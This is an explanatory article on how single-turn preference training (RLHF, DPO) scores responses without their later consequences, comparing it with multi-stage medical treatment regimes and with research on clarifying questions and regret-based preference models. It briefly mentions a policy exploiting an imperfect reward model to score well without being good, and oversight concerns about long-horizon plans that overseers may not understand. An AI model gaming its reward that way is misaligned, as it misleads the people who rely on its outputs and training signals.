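# What single-turn preference training misses about the later consequences of a model's actions

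## How models are trained on comparisons of single responses

Single-turn preference training adjusts a language model to produce responses people prefer. A rater sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce similar responses. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI said it used to train ChatGPT.

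After the rater has judged a response, it goes on to affect what the user writes next, how the conversation ends and what the user does afterwards. If the model works as an agent, carrying out a task by issuing commands, its early commands also change the files or accounts that its later commands act on. The rater's choice reflects these effects only to the extent that the rater foresaw them. Researchers disagree about how much this omission matters and what, if anything, should replace the method.

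### From a prompt to a trained model

Training starts from a base model, which developers have trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush's name and then drifts into unrelated facts and scraps of web pages. Developers therefore train the model on written examples of good answers before they train it on comparisons.

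*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became the standard recipe. A group at OpenAI took prompts, mostly from customers, and sampled several responses to each from the model. About 40 contractors then ranked the responses. Two responses per prompt are enough in principle, but ranking four to nine at a time saved effort, since four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any single choice is noisy evidence.

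A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is a language model with a modified last layer, so that it takes in a prompt x and a response y and puts out one score, r(x,y). A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −log sigmoid(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), averaged over all pairs, where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost.

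The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score therefore has no natural zero. It summarises the choices raters made based on what they could see at the time, and it has no unit such as problems solved or hours saved.

The language model itself now becomes the policy, the rule that picks an action (here, a response) from what has happened so far. It writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is only an approximation of the raters, though, and if the optimisation runs unchecked it finds responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

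maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and sampled responses, π is the policy being trained, and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for the same responses differ. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small β lets it move further away to increase the score. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

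Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the policy on the stored pairs to make the winning response more probable relative to the losing one, using the starting model's probabilities as the baseline. Its data still consist of a prompt and two responses, so everything below about single-turn training also applies to it.

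### Turns, episodes and values

Suppose a pupil asks a model for help with a fractions problem. The model can write out the whole solution or give a hint. Its message and the pupil's reply make up one *turn*. The session from the first question to the last message is an *episode*, and its full record, with every state, action and result in order, is a *trajectory*. The state at any moment includes the conversation so far and things the model cannot see directly, such as how much the pupil has understood. A simple *policy* would be "Give a hint first, and the solution after two failed attempts."

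Suppose the final outcome is 1 if the pupil can do a similar sum alone at the end of the session, and 0 if not. The *value* of a state is the expected final outcome from that state onward under a stated policy. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected final outcome of taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. If 40 pupils in 100 manage the later sum when the model gives the solution at once, and 60 in 100 manage it after a hint, the two Q-values are 0.4 and 0.6. The value of the starting state is 0.6 under a policy that always opens with the hint, and 0.5 under one that gives each response half the time.

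A rater who sees the two opening messages side by side doesn't know either number. The full solution correctly answers the question, and many raters would reasonably pick it. Others might guess that the hint teaches more. The reward model learns from whichever choice they make.

### Why this is a one-step problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the state that the learner faces next, and the learner maximises the sum of rewards over a whole episode. The horizon is the number of steps that count. Single-turn preference training keeps only one term of that sum. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a "bandit environment". It presents a customer's prompt, receives a response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, where one pull of the lever has no effect on the next. The bandit is "contextual"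 because the learner sees some information, here the prompt, before it acts.

The theoretical literature uses the same formulation. In *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025), each piece of human feedback is a single bit that records which of two possible actions a person preferred in one context. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, define single-turn RLHF as a decision process with a horizon of one. Lambert lists the lack of state transitions among the main differences between RLHF and standard reinforcement learning. Prompts come from a dataset, and the model's response to one prompt doesn't affect the next prompt.

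A response consists of many tokens, and the algorithms often treat each token as a separate action. They usually use a discount factor of 1, so a reward counts the same however late it arrives. This setting can be misleading because it applies only within a single response. Training ignores everything after the response ends, which amounts to a discount factor of zero between turns.

With a horizon of one, a response's Q-value equals its reward, because there are no later rewards to add. The optimisation therefore uses r(x,y) as the complete measure of how good the response is. This does no harm if raters' choices happen to track the true Q-values, but if they depart from those values systematically, as they might with the pupil's hint, the training reproduces the error.

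This is true even when the prompt is long. If it contains forty earlier messages, the policy and the reward model both take all forty as input, so the response can depend on the history. But the score does not take in the user's next reply, because nobody has written it yet. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, makes a similar distinction for tests of models. In what it calls static evaluation, the history is fixed and the model's response has no effect on later turns. The survey places most benchmarks in the style of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, in this group. In an interactive task, the next input depends on what the model has just written. A model can therefore train and score well on thousands of long conversations without any of its own responses having affected a later turn.

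### Three ranges of consequence

The consequences that a one-step score leaves out lie at different distances, and they differ in how hard they are to observe.

The earliest consequences of a response appear later in the same conversation. Li and colleagues give the examples of a clarifying question that leads the user to mention a new constraint, and a tutor's intervention that changes the student's next reply. Anyone with the full transcript can see these effects, and a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) can generate rough versions of them.

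Other consequences come after the conversation ends. The user sends the letter, takes the medicine or sits the exam, and the transcript doesn't record what happens. According to Ouyang and colleagues, contractors labeling OpenAI's comparison data at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. The team replaced it with narrower questions that a rater can answer from the text alone, such as whether an output contained violent content or was suitable for a customer assistant. The contractors also hadn't written the prompts, so even without predicting consequences, they had to guess what the user wanted.

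A coding agent that deletes a file or rewrites a shared function changes the environment in which all its later commands run. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a training stage in which the model works on a code repository for up to 200 turns before hidden tests check the result. The computer records every step, so the consequences are easier to observe than those in a user's life, but working out which step caused a failure is a separate problem.

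### Where comparisons sit in current training

Preference training was the central stage of the 2022 recipe and is now one of several. Lambert divides the work that follows base training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a maths answer is right or code passes its tests. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder. Lambert also notes that almost everyone who collects preference data trains on pairwise rankings.

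The makers of the best-known models publish few details, so the clearest evidence comes from developers who release their training recipes. As late as December 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, fitted a reward model to pairs of human preferences with the original Bradley–Terry formula. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before giving its verdict, to compare every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA trained a set of specialist "teacher" models and then merged their skills into one model. The chat teacher went through several rounds of RLHF against a reward model that compares two candidate responses given the conversation so far, so the history again serves as input. In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported running both kinds of reinforcement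 learning at once, with each sample scored by either a checking program or a reward model.

Training methods vary. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model, and adds answers by human experts as examples of style, because training on machine-written text alone tended to make the prose verbose and formulaic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the usual method. For tasks that are hard to check, it drops the conventional reward model and the large volume of human annotation that model requires. Instead, the language model itself grades outputs against written rubrics, with only a small set of human judgements.

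These changes mostly affect who or what judges a response and by what standard, not how many of its later consequences the score covers. Developers can still use a rubric, or a program that marks maths answers, to grade a single response as soon as the model has written it. The score covers later consequences only when developers calculate it after more of the episode has taken place, as they do when they train agents on the results of whole tasks. NVIDIA used no single-step exercises for its agentic teacher in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. One-step scoring is still most common for ordinary conversation, where no test suite runs at the end.

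### Four views of what to do

Some researchers hold that raters already look ahead, so their choice between two responses reflects where they expect each one to lead. Lang and colleagues argue that raters should compare whole conversations, because the value of one message can depend on the messages that follow. Others hold that raters should give feedback only after seeing the real or simulated outcome, so that they don't have to predict it. Opponents of lengthening the horizon consider short-sighted training safer, because it doesn't reward a model for plans whose benefits emerge over many steps and that its overseers may not understand.

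## Why judging one decision at a time misleads in medicine

Doctors treating chronic illnesses have long faced a version of this problem, because they give a series of treatments and each one changes the patient's condition before the next. Since the early 2000s, statisticians have developed methods for choosing the first treatment in such a series. They found that the treatment with the best early results isn't always the best one to start with.

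A *dynamic treatment regime* is a doctor's policy for choosing treatments. It has one decision rule per stage, and each rule chooses a treatment based on the patient's history so far. For example, a regime might start with medication and add therapy after two months if the patient is still drinking heavily. The optimal regime is the one that would give the best average outcome if the whole population followed it. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) credits the idea to the statistician Susan Murphy and the epidemiologist James Robins. *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) showed how to estimate the best rules from experiments or ordinary patient records using regret functions, which measure how much worse each treatment is than the best one available.

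### Two decisions about alcohol dependence

*An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies* (Murphy, 2005) explains why early results mislead, using a simplified treatment programme for people dependent on alcohol who have just finished an intensive outpatient course. The doctor first chooses between medication and cognitive behavioural therapy. The medication is a drug that blocks opioid receptors, given with a little counselling. Cognitive behavioural therapy is a talking therapy that teaches people to change habits of thought and behaviour.

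Over the next two months, clinicians record how much each patient drinks, whether the patient keeps to the treatment and how well the patient manages alone. They class patients who still drink heavily as non-responders and the others as responders. The doctor then makes a second choice, and the options depend on the result:

- A responder gets either telephone monitoring or telephone monitoring with counselling.
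- A non-responder either switches to the other first-stage treatment or "steps up" to a combination of medication, therapy and a programme to strengthen motivation.

The final outcome is the percentage of days without alcohol over a year, and the doctor wants the pair of rules that gives the highest average. A trial that stopped after two months would compare only how many patients had responded to each first treatment.

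### Working backwards from the last decision

Call the first treatment a1, the information available after two months s2, the second treatment a2 and the final outcome Y. Nothing follows the second decision, so the doctor can judge it by the final outcome alone. For each possible history, the best achievable average is

V2(s2, a1) = max over a2 of E[Y | s2, a1, a2]

Here E is the average outcome among patients with that history who receive that second treatment. Murphy calls V2 the optimal benefit-to-go. It is the value of the patient's state at two months if the doctor makes the best choice from there on. The doctor then goes back to the first decision and chooses a1 to maximise

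E[V2(S2, a1)]

This is the average of V2 over all the conditions patients might be in after treatment a1. In Murphy's full version, the first choice can also depend on what the doctor knows beforehand, such as the severity of the addiction. The method is called backward induction because it solves the last decision first and uses the answer to solve the one before it.

Some invented numbers show how the calculation can overturn an early result.

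| | Medication first | Therapy first |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who respond within two months | 60% | 50% |
| Days abstinent, responders with monitoring only | 65% | 60% |
| Days abstinent, responders with monitoring and counselling | 65% | 80% |
| Days abstinent, non-responders on their best second treatment | 20% | 20% |
| Average if all responders get monitoring only | 47% | 40% |
| Average if responders get their best follow-up | 47% | 50% |

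After two months, medication looks better because 60% of patients respond to it, compared with 50% for therapy. Responders to medication do equally well with or without counselling, so their V2 is 65. Counselling helps responders to therapy, so their V2 is 80. For all non-responders, V2 is 20. The average is therefore 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 20 = 47 for medication and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 for therapy. These averages are the Q-values of the two first treatments when the best second treatment follows, and they show that therapy is the better start.

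Researchers have to estimate these averages from data. Q-learning, a common method, uses the same backward order. Researchers first fit a regression that predicts the final outcome from a patient's history and second treatment, and use it to find the best second treatment for each patient. They then replace each patient's actual outcome with the prediction for that treatment, and fit another regression to find the best first treatment. Wang and Tom demonstrate this on 500 simulated patients, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes. The average outcome was 999. The model predicted an average of 1,059 if each patient received their best second treatment, and 1,114 if they received the best treatment at both stages.

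These predictions are only as accurate as the regressions. An error in the last stage's regression carries over to the one before it. Taking a maximum also makes the relationship that the earlier regression has to fit nonlinear, so a linear model may fit the earlier stage badly even if it fits the last stage exactly.

Wu, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?*, applied Q-learning to a trial that added antidepressants to patients' mood stabilisers. They contrast this method with a "myopic strategy", which looks only at the early effects of the current treatment. They point out that a first treatment may relieve symptoms for a while but look much less useful once the analysis includes later decisions. Their estimated regime suggested that patients with a manic or hypomanic episode before their depression might do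 better without an antidepressant. They offered this as a hypothesis for further trials, and their data were limited because the trial had lost information on 104 of its 365 patients after six weeks.

### An early treatment can make a later one work better

Murphy gives several reasons why the first treatment that looks best may be the wrong one. One, which is built into the invented numbers above, is that patients who go through therapy learn how to use counselling, so they benefit when a counsellor later calls them. Patients who took medication haven't learned this, so the calls add nothing to simple monitoring. Therapy may then be the better first treatment even if it produces no more responders than medication.

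*A case study of SMART attributes* (Moodie, Karran and Shortreed, 2016) notes that a trial with a single decision point can't detect an effect of this kind. Such a trial has no second treatment whose success could vary with the first. Murphy's solution was a trial that randomises patients again at every stage.

It might seem enough to follow patients for the whole year after a trial of first treatments. But patients in such trials usually go on to some standard follow-up, or to whatever their local services offer. The trial then identifies the first treatment with the highest

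E[Y | a1, followed by the standard treatment]

when the doctor needs the one with the highest

E[Y | a1, followed by the best treatment for that patient]

Suppose the standard follow-up in the invented table is monitoring without counselling. Medication then comes out ahead, 47 to 40, and a year of careful measurement would confirm that result. The result is correct for a clinic that can offer only monitoring, but it would lead a clinic that can also offer counselling to the wrong choice. Long follow-up therefore isn't a complete remedy, because the value of a first step depends on which later steps are available and how well people choose among them.

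### Patients who fail different treatments are different people

Murphy's other reason applies even if no treatment changes how well a later one works. It is a form of Berkson's fallacy, which arises when researchers select people based on a result that has several causes. Among the people selected, those causes become correlated even if they were unrelated before.

Suppose half the patients have highly structured lives and half have chaotic ones, and the doctor doesn't know which patient is which. Medication fails 30% of patients in both groups. Therapy fails only 10% of those with structured lives but 50% of those with chaotic lives. Overall, each treatment fails 30% of patients, so a two-month trial would call them equal. (Murphy heads these figures "Probability of response", but the calculation uses them as rates of non-response.)

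A non-responder with a structured life will be abstinent on 20% of days after a switch and 30% after a step-up. A non-responder with a chaotic life will be abstinent on 15% of days after a switch and 10% after a step-up, possibly because the more demanding programme is hard to keep to. These figures are the same whichever treatment came first. With 200 patients starting on each treatment, the results are as follows.

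| Group | Structured lives | Chaotic lives | Days abstinent after switch | Days abstinent after step-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who fail medication | 30 | 30 | 17.5% | 20% |
| 60 who fail therapy | 10 | 50 | 15.8% | 13.3% |

The last row weights each group by its size: (10 × 20 + 50 × 15) / 60 = 15.8 for a switch, and (10 × 30 + 50 × 10) / 60 = 13.3 for a step-up. The step-up is therefore the best second treatment after medication, and the switch is the best after therapy. Researchers who tested second treatments only on people who had failed medication would recommend the step-up to everyone. That advice would leave people who had failed therapy 2.5 percentage points worse off.

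The first treatment here only affects which patients are left for the second. Therapy works for most people with structured lives, so the patients it fails to help mostly have chaotic ones. A doctor who could see how each patient lived would step up treatment for some and switch it for others, which would raise the averages to 22.5% after medication and 17.5% after therapy. This is one reason Murphy is interested in second-stage rules that use more than response alone, such as how well a patient has kept to the treatment.

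The table covers only the non-responders, so it can't show which treatment should come first. That also depends on how the responders do over the year. Of the 140 people who respond to therapy, 90 have structured lives, compared with 70 of the 140 who respond to medication, so therapy's responders may do better.

Researchers can sometimes study each stage separately and combine the results. Murphy mentions problems in which the early decisions are diagnostic tests and only the last is a treatment. A test provides information about the patient without changing their condition. If the present state also contains everything about the past that matters for the future (a Markov assumption), separate experiments can be enough.

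### A trial in which the order mattered

Murphy's numbers are illustrative, but Murphy also co-authored a later trial that tested the order of treatments on real patients. In *Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD*, Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues (2016) recruited 152 children aged 5 to 12 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, of whom 146 completed the study. They randomly assigned the children to start the school year with either a low dose of methylphenidate, a stimulant, or a modest behavioural programme. The programme consisted of eight group training sessions for parents and a daily report card from the teacher, with rewards at home for good days.

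After eight weeks, and every month after that, the researchers checked whether each child needed more help at home or at school. If so, they randomly chose whether to strengthen the child's current treatment or add the other one.

Medication alone was sufficient at school for 53% of the children who started with it, while the behavioural programme alone was sufficient for 33%, so medication was the better start by that measure. But at the end of the year, classroom observers counted 12.6 rule violations an hour among children who had started with medication and 8.4 among those who had started with the behavioural programme, a statistically significant difference.

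The researchers also compared the four regimes contained in the trial.

| First treatment | If the child needs more | Rule violations per hour | Disciplinary events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Stronger behavioural | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Behavioural | Add medication | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Medication | Stronger medication | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| Medication | Add behavioural | 14.3 | 5.5 |

Starting with the behavioural programme and adding medication if needed led to an average of 9.3 violations an hour, while the reverse order led to 14.3. Both averages include the children who did well on the first treatment alone, which keeps the comparison fair. The gap is wider among only the children who went on to the second treatment, at 9.4 against 17.1, but that comparison is subject to Berkson's fallacy because the two groups had failed different first treatments.

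Attendance at parent training is a plausible explanation. Of the parents who began with the training, 69% attended enough sessions to count as an adequate dose. When the researchers offered it only after medication hadn't been enough, 11% did, and 60% attended no group sessions. Pelham and colleagues suggest that parents who had started with an easy treatment were reluctant to take up a demanding one, though the trial couldn't test this. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets all the families who started with training against only the 35 families in the other group whose children still had problems on medication. Still, differences between the families would have to be very large to account for the whole gap.

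More children in the behavioural group went on to a second treatment, so some of their advantage may come from getting more treatment overall. This matters more for understanding the result than for choosing a regime, because the extra treatment is a consequence of how the child started. A more serious limitation is that teachers' and parents' ratings of ADHD symptoms hardly differed between the two starting treatments. The trial was also only large enough to compare first treatments reliably, so the ranking of the four regimes is less certain. Overall, the trial is good evidence that treatment order affected classroom behaviour, but weaker evidence about the children's condition in general.

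### The same calculation for a conversation

Suppose a user sends a model an ambiguous request. The model can guess what the user means and answer, or ask a clarifying question. The numbers below are invented, and the ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| First message | Raters' score | What happens next | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.7 | 60% of guesses are right; users get a quarter of the other 40% repaired | 70% |
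| Ask a question | 0.4 | 90% of users reply; 95% of them get a right answer | 85.5% |
| Ask a question, with weaker second answers | 0.4 | 90% of users reply; 70% of them get a right answer | 63% |

Single-turn preference training uses only the raters' scores, so it teaches the model to answer at once. Backward induction starts with the second message and works back to the first. If the model asks a question first, the user replies 90% of the time, and the model's best answer is then right 95% of the time. If the user leaves, the problem stays unsolved, so asking solves 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of problems. An immediate answer is right 60% of the time, and a quarter of the remaining problems are solved later, so answering at once solves 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70. Asking therefore solves 15.5 more problems in every hundred.

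The advantage disappears if the model makes poor use of the reply. If only 70% of its second answers are right, asking solves 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of problems, and answering at once is better. With these reply rates, asking is worthwhile only if the second answer is right more than about 78% of the time. Asking also takes up the user's time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in a benchmark that scores whole dialogues. A model gets one point for identifying what the user meant, with deductions for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions. Under a similar rule, asking in the invented example stops being worthwhile once the deduction for the extra turn exceeds 0.155 of a solved problem.

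In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tried something close to this on real questions. They suspected that models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters see only the conversation so far, so a complete answer that assumes one meaning may look better than a question that leaves the job unfinished. They took factual questions that different annotators had answered differently, and treated each answer as what one user wanted. A user simulator replied to the clarifying question for each user, and a model then gave its final answer. They labeled as preferred whichever opening message got the most users the answer they wanted. In a tie, they chose the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

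Models trained on these labels had F1 scores 4–5% higher than models trained on ordinary single-turn preferences. F1 here measures how well a model's answers match the full set that users wanted. The gain was consistent across three base models but much smaller than in the invented example. It may also overstate what real users would gain, since the simulated users never lost patience and left. Zhang and colleagues used one separately trained model to write every answer that followed a question. This isolates the effect of the question, but it is also a fixed follow-up of the kind Murphy warned about. A model that is better or worse at using replies might do better with different questions, or with none.

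*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a single case in which the ranking of two responses reverses when later turns are counted. A user asked for code to split a text file into tokens and left several details open. One response guessed the details, and the other asked the user about them. The guess, which looked more complete, scored higher on a reward for helpfulness. The question scored higher on a reward calculated from simulated later turns, by the widest margin when the simulation ran two or three turns ahead. The guess eventually led to a wrong solution. The case was chosen to check that the rewards behaved as intended, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how often it does.

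The last row of the table has a counterpart in research. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on dialogues in which it may be unclear what the user is referring to. Before any training for the task, the model asked questions in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It was right 78.2% of the time, and its average reward was 0.486 after the penalty for asking. When it always answered at once, the same model was right 79.2% of the time and its average reward was 0.584. Asking became more useful with training. After supervised fine-tuning, a model asked exactly two questions before answering in 89.1% of the cases that needed two, which a developer who looked only at the untrained model could miss. As with counselling after therapy, the value of the first step depended on how well the later ones went.

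A clarifying question reveals what the user wants, much as a diagnostic test reveals a patient's condition, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that it has other effects too. If it didn't, developers could study questions and answers separately and combine the results. In the experiment, 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant's help, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

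Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault in the part of the decision that a question had covered. In the invented example, asking improves the second answer but makes the user less likely to correct it if it is wrong. The first message changes the user, much as therapy changed the patients who later received counselling, but here the change makes the later step less reliable.

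Berkson's fallacy can also mislead a developer who uses chat logs to learn how best to reply to dissatisfied users. Users who are dissatisfied after a direct answer may mostly be people who meant something unusual, while those who are dissatisfied after a clarifying question may mostly be people who find it hard to say what they want. A reply that works well for one group may not suit the other, even if their complaints read the same.

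### Where the analogy is weak

A longer horizon only helps if developers know what to measure at the end of it. Medicine usually has an agreed outcome. Murphy's patients want more days without alcohol, and Wang and Tom assume a final outcome on which higher numbers are better. Most conversations have no such measure. One user wants a quick answer and another wants to learn, and the log seldom records whether either succeeded. Even in medicine, the choice of measure can matter. In the ADHD trial, strengthening the behavioural programme led to the fewest rule violations, but adding medication led to the fewest disciplinary events.

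The list of treatments is also short and fixed. Researchers can assign dozens of patients to each option and compare averages, and the standard methods assume that every option has some chance of being used at every stage. But a model can write an enormous number of first messages. Even "ask a clarifying question" covers many possible messages, some useful and some irritating, and almost no exact message appears twice in the same situation. Developers therefore have to estimate the value of one message from the results of similar ones, which leaves much more room for error.

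Training also changes the later steps. In the alcohol example, the effect of telephone counselling depends on a patient's history, including the first treatment, but for patients with the same history it stays the same whatever regime the researchers adopt. But a language model writes its first and second messages with the same parameters, so training that makes it ask more questions may also change how well it uses the replies. The 95% in the invented example could then rise or fall. The 15.5-point advantage describes the model before training, so developers would have to measure it again as training went on.

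Finally, a rating differs from an early medical result. After two months, Murphy's clinicians have measured how much each patient drinks, whereas a rater comparing two messages has to judge them before the user has replied. That judgement may already include a guess about the reply. The medical work shows that early outcomes can point to the wrong first step, but it doesn't show whether raters make the same mistake.

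## The view that raters already look ahead

A rater who chooses the hint over the full solution has probably thought about what the pupil will do next. If raters usually do this, and do it well, their choice between two messages already reflects what each one leads to, and training on single responses loses very little. Whether this is true depends on what people compare when they state a preference.

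### Two models of what a preference expresses

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied tasks in which a person compares two *segments*, or short stretches of a trajectory. Most earlier research assumed that people compare the *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards inside each segment:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = sigmoid(R(σ₁) − R(σ₂))

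Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two segments, and R(σ) is the sum of the rewards in segment σ. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a sum of rewards in place of a single score.

The formula gives odd results in simple cases. Suppose a vehicle loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. On one path it moves two steps towards the goal, and on another it moves two steps away. Both paths have a partial return of −2, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, although most people would presumably choose the one that gets closer.

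Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones available:

regret(σ) = sum over the steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)]

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = sigmoid(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

V\*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and Q\*(s,a) is the Q-value of action a in that state under the same policy. The difference Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s) is the *optimal advantage*, A\*(s,a), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Regret is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed.

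When an action taken in a given state always has the same result, the regret of a segment simplifies to V\*(start) − [R(σ) + V\*(end)]. If the goal is five steps away, the value of the starting point is −5. The path away from the goal ends seven steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The path towards the goal ends three steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The regret formula gives the path towards the goal a 98% chance of being preferred.

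The two models also rank two cars differently when one is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet and the other escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has lost no points yet. A person who judges by regret looks at where each car is heading and prefers the second. That person would also mark down buying a winning lottery ticket, as a poor decision that happened to turn out well.

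The models agree in one important case, when two segments start in the same state, involve no chance and run to the end of the task. No later rewards remain to be foreseen, and comparing regret is the same as comparing the rewards received.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to find out which model describes people better. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move subtracted one or two points depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars, and participants drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers removed people who failed a comprehension test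 or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

They then measured how well each model predicted people's choices, using a loss that is lower when the model gives those choices a higher probability.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to a person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss back into a probability. Neither model predicts individual answers well, but the regret model does better. A second analysis supports the idea that people looked ahead. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people tended to choose the path that left the van better placed for the rest of the journey, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

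The researchers also used the preferences to train policies. With fewer than about 100 preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one, though the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. The setup favored the partial return model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help it. Without that batch, it produced policies worse than random driving.

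Some evidence also comes from outside this experiment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) points to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who popularized the partial-return model. The reward functions fitted in that work gave credit for rewards that hadn't arrived yet, which suggests that the raters were anticipating them.

### Why a discount factor of zero may do no harm

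Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what a standard reward model learns if people judge by regret. In single-turn training, each segment is one action, a whole response y to a prompt x. The regret formula then becomes

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(A\*(x,y) − A\*(x,y′))

This is the formula from ordinary preference training, with the optimal advantage A\* in place of the reward r. Training fits whichever function best explains the raters' choices, so a developer who thinks the result is a reward function has actually fitted an estimate of the optimal advantage.

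The best response to any prompt has an advantage of zero, and worse responses have negative advantages. If the estimate is exact, a model that picks the highest-scoring response at every turn therefore follows the best policy for the whole conversation, even though it never looks ahead to later turns.

The same reasoning explains why the discount factor stops mattering. Suppose a developer treats A\* as a reward and adds it up over the conversation with a discount factor γ. The highest reward available in every state is zero, so the most that any policy can collect from the next turn onwards is also zero. The Q-value of a response is then

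A\*(x,y) + γ × 0 = A\*(x,y)

which is the same for any γ. The later rewards add nothing because the rater has already counted the later consequences.

Under the partial-return model, by contrast, a discount factor of zero is hard to justify. Changing the discount factor often changes which policy is best, but comparisons of single actions can't show which discount factor is right. Knox and colleagues call the choice of zero arbitrary and think regret gives a more consistent account of why the method works so well in practice. Their account changes only what the score means, not the training code.

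In the invented example of the clarifying question, the optimal advantage is 0 for asking and 0.70 − 0.855 = −0.155 for answering at once. A far-sighted rater therefore favours the question, and a reward model trained on such raters gives it the higher score. On this view, the example's original assumption that raters scored the direct answer higher is wrong.

Raters would only need to rank the two messages correctly, without knowing any of these numbers. An experienced tutor can often tell that a hint is better even if they can't estimate how many pupils it will help. This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, because the raters' task would be much easier than the formulas imply.

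### Adding the scores up can introduce a bias

If raters do judge by regret, a developer might still want to make the model more far-sighted by summing the reward model's scores over a whole conversation. This would be harmless if the reward model estimated regret exactly, but in practice its estimates are inexact, and summing them can make the model worse.

The scores have no natural zero, which is a problem when episodes vary in length. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preferences between equally long segments, but it can change the best policy. In the task where each step loses one point, the best policy is to reach the goal quickly, but adding two points to every step makes it best to avoid the goal forever.

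Knox and colleagues found that estimated advantages have this problem when developers use them as rewards. Whether the resulting policy tries to finish the task or avoids finishing it depends on loops, paths that return to their starting state. If any loop has a positive total score, the policy can repeat it indefinitely instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the policy finishes even when it would do better to continue.

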